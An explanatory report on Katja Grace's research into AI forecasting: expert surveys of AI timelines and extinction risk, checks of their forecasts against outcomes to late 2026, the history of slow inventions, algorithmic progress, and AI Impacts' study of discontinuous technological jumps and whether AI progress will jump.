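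Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which the team read and sorted thousands of written answers. They found worries "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. This is compatible with Grace's result, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still write about misinformation when asked what worries them. Grace concedes that "a 5% risk of extinction" overstates what her respondents said, because her questions combine extinction with other outcomes, such as permanent disempowerment, which some clearly had in mind.

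People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but wants a whole number would write 0 or 1. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't explain why changing the form of the question had such a large effect.

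### Whether researchers can forecast

The 2017 paper also raises this doubt, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation. In the researchers' favour, it argues that progress in many technologies has been quite regular over long periods, and that the average of many people's guesses is usually more accurate than one guess picked at random.

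Grace told 80,000 Hours that such guesses are only weak evidence. In the *FAQ* she points out that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. They also seem unaware of the disagreement, since more than half of those asked in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

Grace defends the survey much as she had defended estimates on Meteuphoric. She argues that any decision about whether to rush or regulate a technology already depends on guesses about its effects, and she would rather hear the guesses of several thousand informed people than rely on unspoken ones. She also thinks the survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, and the accuracy of the survey's predicted dates doesn't affect that conclusion.

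### The forecasts against the record

The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, many with predicted dates early enough to check. Levermore (2023) scored them for AI Impacts, using the answers of respondents who had named years. Levermore judged that 10 of the tasks had been done by February 2023, while the researchers had expected about 9.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if all their dates had been one and a half times later, and to about 0.29 if they had been one and a half times sooner.

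The researchers had the overall pace about right but were worse at predicting which tasks machines would master first. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which also adds up to about nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore's method rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, so it may understate their skill. Progress had been faster than they expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. For instance, they had given machines an even chance of folding laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, but Levermore judged that no machine could do it yet.

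Levermore couldn't score the respondents who gave probabilities, because their earliest deadline was ten years after the survey. That deadline passed in mid-2026. The table shows the median answers to both forms of the question and the paper's combined date.

| Task | Year named for an even chance | Chance given for success by 2026 | Combined date | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
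| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | 2024 | Done, close to the forecast |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 25% | 2026 | Done by about 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | Partly, on some highway routes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 5% | 2050 | Done by late 2025 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 1% | 2049 | Unsettled |
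| Do publishable mathematical research | 2066 | 5% | 2059 | Proofs done, choice of theorems less clear |

The accuracy of the essay forecast depends on how the question was asked. Researchers who named a year were almost exactly right, while those who gave a probability thought success by 2026 unlikely. The truck forecast is harder to judge. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but a truck driver's job also includes driving on city streets, in bad weather and in loading yards. The bestseller forecast is about whether an AI can write a book good enough for the list, but a place on the list also depends on marketing and the author's name.

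The largest errors were in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

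This far exceeds what the survey's wording required of a single theorem, but the task was to come up with publishable theorems as well as prove them, "routinely and autonomously". Bernhard Riemann had conjectured this one, and Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI proofs of other open problems in 2026 make it easier to accept that AI can do this "routinely". Even on a strict reading of the task, AI could prove such theorems more than thirty years before the combined date.

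Later forecasters made the same mistake with much less excuse. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need another 27 years to solve one, according to VentureBeat, but it took about three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving one by 2040.

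*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same bias in forecasts covering the previous 18 months. AI experts did better than superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. This is a reason to think that 2061 was too late for HLMI as well, though a weaker one than the mathematics alone suggests. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including the physical ones on which the researchers had been too optimistic.

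## Why invention is slow and when it jumps

The history of other technologies, like researchers' forecasts, is evidence about how fast AI will advance, and Grace worked on the history for longer. She asked on Meteuphoric why early inventions took so long. For MIRI and AI Impacts, she measured how quickly technologies improved and how often they made sudden jumps.

### Rope, the wheel and writing

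The puzzle in *Why did everything take so long* is that people were supposedly modern in their behaviour 50,000 years ago, yet by Grace's dates rope appeared only 28,000 years ago, the wheel by about 4000 BC and writing in 3000 BC. The MetaFilter thread *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* repeats these dates. Readers suggested many explanations, which Grace put into an expanded list in a follow-up post, and most of them belong to five groups.

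| Explanation | How it would delay an invention | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concepts | People who have never seen rope don't think of making it | The invention has one origin, though many peoples had the materials |
| Missing prerequisites | A wheel is little use without roads, or tools to make it | The invention follows soon after the last thing it needs |
| Small populations | Few people are thinking, and small groups forget what they learn | Large, connected populations invent more, and isolated ones lose skills |
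| Social costs | New tools make their owner stand out or look lazy | People know about the invention and refuse it |
| Lost records | People had the thing, but it rotted | Archaeologists keep finding older examples |

Several of these could be true at once, and different inventions may have been slow for different reasons. For the wheel, missing prerequisites fit best. In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the anthropologist David Anthony attributes the delay to the carpentry. A wheel and axle must fit each other closely, and a rough version doesn't work, so nobody could develop one through small improvements. Cast copper chisels became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC, and Anthony dates the wheel to about 3500 BC, a short delay compared with the tens of thousands of years before it.

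But people sometimes have everything they need for an obvious invention and still don't make it. Suitcases went without wheels for decades. When the inventor Bernard Sadow took a wheeled one to New York's department stores, they all told him he was crazy and that nobody would pull luggage.

The bow may be a case of a missing concept. An article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens argues that if the bow were obvious, people in different parts of the world would have invented it repeatedly, but it seems to have spread from a single inventor in Africa. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a weapon that useful might spread before anyone else had time to invent it.

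Grace's list includes the claim that people did less thinking in total between 50,000 and 28,000 years ago than in the last hundred years. A rough calculation supports this. With a constant population of two million, those 22,000 years contain 44 billion years of human life, while the last century contains over 400 billion. Today's population lives through 44 billion years in less than six. This makes the long wait for rope less strange, but Grace's point was that one person who wanted rope should be able to work it out in a day. A LessWrong reader doubted this, guessing that even someone who already understood rope would need longer.

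For rope, though, the date is probably wrong. Hakai Magazine's *The Long, Knotty, World-Spanning Story of String* describes flax fibres about 30,000 years old, some knotted or dyed turquoise and pink, which don't look like a first attempt. EarthDate's *The thing about string* lists a mammoth ivory tool about 40,000 years old, from Hohle Fels cave in Germany, with holes for twisting strands into rope. A MetaFilter reader quoted a report of twisted plant fibres at a 90,000-year-old Neanderthal site in France, and EarthDate describes shells at least 120,000 years old with wear that may come from hanging on a string.

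The shells are indirect evidence, and the French fibres are less than a millimetre long, so neither proves that anyone had rope. The ivory tool is better evidence, and it removes 12,000 of the 22,000 years that Grace wanted to explain. Fibre rots, so the oldest surviving piece is unlikely to be nearly as old as the first one made. Decay explains the late start of writing less well, because clay tablets last, although notes on bark would have rotted.

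The 50,000-year starting point is doubtful too. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011) disputes the old assumption that the earliest *Homo sapiens* were very different from us. If they weren't, people like us took even longer to invent the wheel than Grace thought.

### Progress in six kinds of algorithm

Grace had already studied progress in algorithms, for which there are much better records. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a technical report that MIRI (2013) released on 2 August, collects data on solvers for logic problems, game-playing programs, factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. Grace wanted to know what might happen in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an explosion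 might take about that long.

Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points. At 50 Elo points a year, a program should score about 57% against one from the year before and about 95% against one from ten years before.

Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. (A stone is one extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board at the start as a handicap.) In both Go and chess, Grace's estimates were consistent with faster hardware accounting for about half the improvement, though the chess figures were very noisy. Over the six areas as a whole, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

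Rates differed a lot elsewhere. In competitions, logic solvers got 5 to 15% better each year, while some optimization programs roughly doubled in speed. Grace warned that optimization had attracted attention partly because it had improved so fast. She trusted competitions more than accounts written afterwards, whose writers could choose the problems that had gone well. She also warned that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. For instance, translation programs were gaining fewer percentage points of accuracy each year, but a point gained at 90% accuracy may be worth much more to users than one gained at 30%.

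In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) list Grace's work on logic solvers and factoring among earlier studies of particular algorithms. They thought claims about algorithmic progress often relied on poor data or narrow problems, and based their own analysis on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

Grace's report was least useful as a guide to machine learning. She found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy, with faster progress only on some vision tasks, but AI Impacts later added a note that progress in machine learning seemed to have sped up by 2017. She also found that algorithms mostly improve in small steps, along a fairly smooth curve, which led her to ask at AI Impacts whether this was normal for technology or whether some technologies jump.

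### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts began looking for jumps in its first months and finished most of the work in April 2020. AI Impacts (2020) names Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as the main authors.

AI Impacts defined a jump, or discontinuity, as a single advance that exceeds the earlier trend, and measured its size in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a record stands at 100 and has been rising by 2 a year, so it should reach 102 next year. If it reaches 162 instead, it is 60 above the trend, which equals 30 extra years of progress.

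AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything bigger as large. It also defines a jump as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation, which the researchers judged by eye.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes it possible to compare bridges with bombs, but the result depends on the curve fitted to that progress. In the thousand years or so before 1945, the best explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT. Early nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times, an enormous jump by any of the following estimates. If the earlier growth was linear, it added 0.0015 a year, and the bomb came three million years early. If it was exponential, doubling every 500 years, the bomb came about 5,600 years early. AI Impacts, using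 more detailed data, got about 7,000 years.

Whether the steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump depends almost entirely on the curve fitted to earlier ships. It weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no complete data on the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's for comparison, and the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of their exponential trend. But the navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. It apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship, so the steeper curve was a poor predictor of later ship sizes.

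### The ten large jumps

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, Grace (2020) reported results for 38 trends. Ten events had caused large, robust jumps, and 53 had caused smaller or less certain ones.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
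| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
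| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature for conducting without resistance | 140 |

A large jump on one measure can be a small improvement in practice. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than ordinary explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were cheaper for the same effect.

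Some jumps came from steady progress reaching a threshold. Planes got faster year by year after 1903, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. John Alcock and Arthur Brown did this in 1919, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liners. Intercontinental missiles were similar, because a ballistic missile must be extremely fast to travel that far. Grace thought anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

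Jumps were more common than Grace had believed. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large robust jump, and on average about 14% of a trend's total progress came from such jumps. Fifteen trends had sharp changes in their growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace called this link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that somebody should check.

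None of these frequencies holds for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps. Discover reported that it offered people between $50 and $500 for suggesting a strong example. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The frequencies also depend on the mix of measures. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each when Grace included the doubtful ones, and all other trends averaged 0.7.

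Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. Progress in chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. The image-recognition data covered only two earlier years, too few to establish much of a trend.

### Whether AI will jump

In February 2018, before it had finished this work, AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page on whether to expect a jump in progress near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Such a jump could give one group a decisive advantage over everyone else and would leave little time to react. AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

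The strongest of them is probably the intelligence explosion. People have never been able to improve their own brains much, but AI systems could help design better AI systems, which would be even better at that work. Even if each step were only slightly faster than the last, the whole process could look like a jump from outside. AI Impacts replied that such feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. This is a reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't show that AI research would behave like the usual case. AI Impacts accepted that it could be persuaded otherwise by a model based on measured relationships between the relevant quantities.

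AI Impacts' best argument against a jump was that copying a human-level system wouldn't cause one. Once somebody has built such a system, they can run it on huge numbers of computers, which seems to add a vast amount of intelligence overnight. AI Impacts replied that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Similarly, if last year's AI was nearly as good and already ran on the same computers, copying the new one changes little. The argument holds only if the earlier system was nearly as good, and it leaves open whether something other than copying would cause a jump.

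Another argument, from evolution, is that humans are far more successful than other apes in many ways despite the small evolutionary distance, so a modest improvement in AI might also have huge effects. AI Impacts suggested that our advantage may come more from language and shared inventions than from individual intelligence. Grace's puzzle about early invention fits this reply well, because people with much the same brains as ours went tens of thousands of years without the wheel.

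AI Impacts was probably too quick to dismiss the argument that uneven skills could make progress jump. A machine can't replace a worker until it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts answered that people can use machines for the easier parts in the meantime, as drivers already do for navigation, which spreads the gains out. It admitted that this isn't always possible, since a computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster. It also said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. Transatlantic flight comes close to being an example, since planes couldn't cross the ocean until they had enough range, and by then they were much faster than ships.

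The 2018 page also relied on an "extremely low base rate" of jumps, citing about five verified cases of more than ten years. In April 2020, Grace reported ten jumps of more than a century. AI Impacts edited the page the next month but left the figure of about five unchanged.

Whether the base rate is extremely low depends on how one counts. In Grace's data, the chance of a large robust jump in a given trend was about 0.1% a year, which is low. But the share of progress that came in jumps, about 14%, is more relevant to whether the last stretch of progress before AGI will come all at once. The true share for a typical technology is presumably smaller, because AI Impacts picked its trends for their jumps. Estimating how much smaller would require a more random sample, and Grace listed that as a question for later work.

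### The pace of AI in 2026

AI progress has sped up on several measures since then. One is the length of the longest tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, discusses estimates of this length by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR had found that the length doubled every 7 months, but for models released from 2024 on, it doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

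Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress starting around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. But one of its four measures, based on unusual coding tasks, showed no acceleration. Those tasks allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that developers hadn't been training models to work under such restrictions.

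In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they haven't seen, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

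AI Impacts wouldn't have counted this as a jump. Ten months at seven times the old rate amounts to nearly six years of progress, or about five years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts set its threshold at ten years. But that threshold suits slow technologies better than fast ones. Five years at the old pace is longer than the time from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, so a gain too small for AI Impacts to record could still change a great deal. It is less clear how much this gain matters, because a fall in loss doesn't translate directly into better work. Grace described this problem with measures in 2013.

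METR's calculation also doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration by helping with research, as the argument for an intelligence explosion would predict. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

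The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless much had changed in a few weeks or Kavukcuoglu was counting help that the index doesn't detect.
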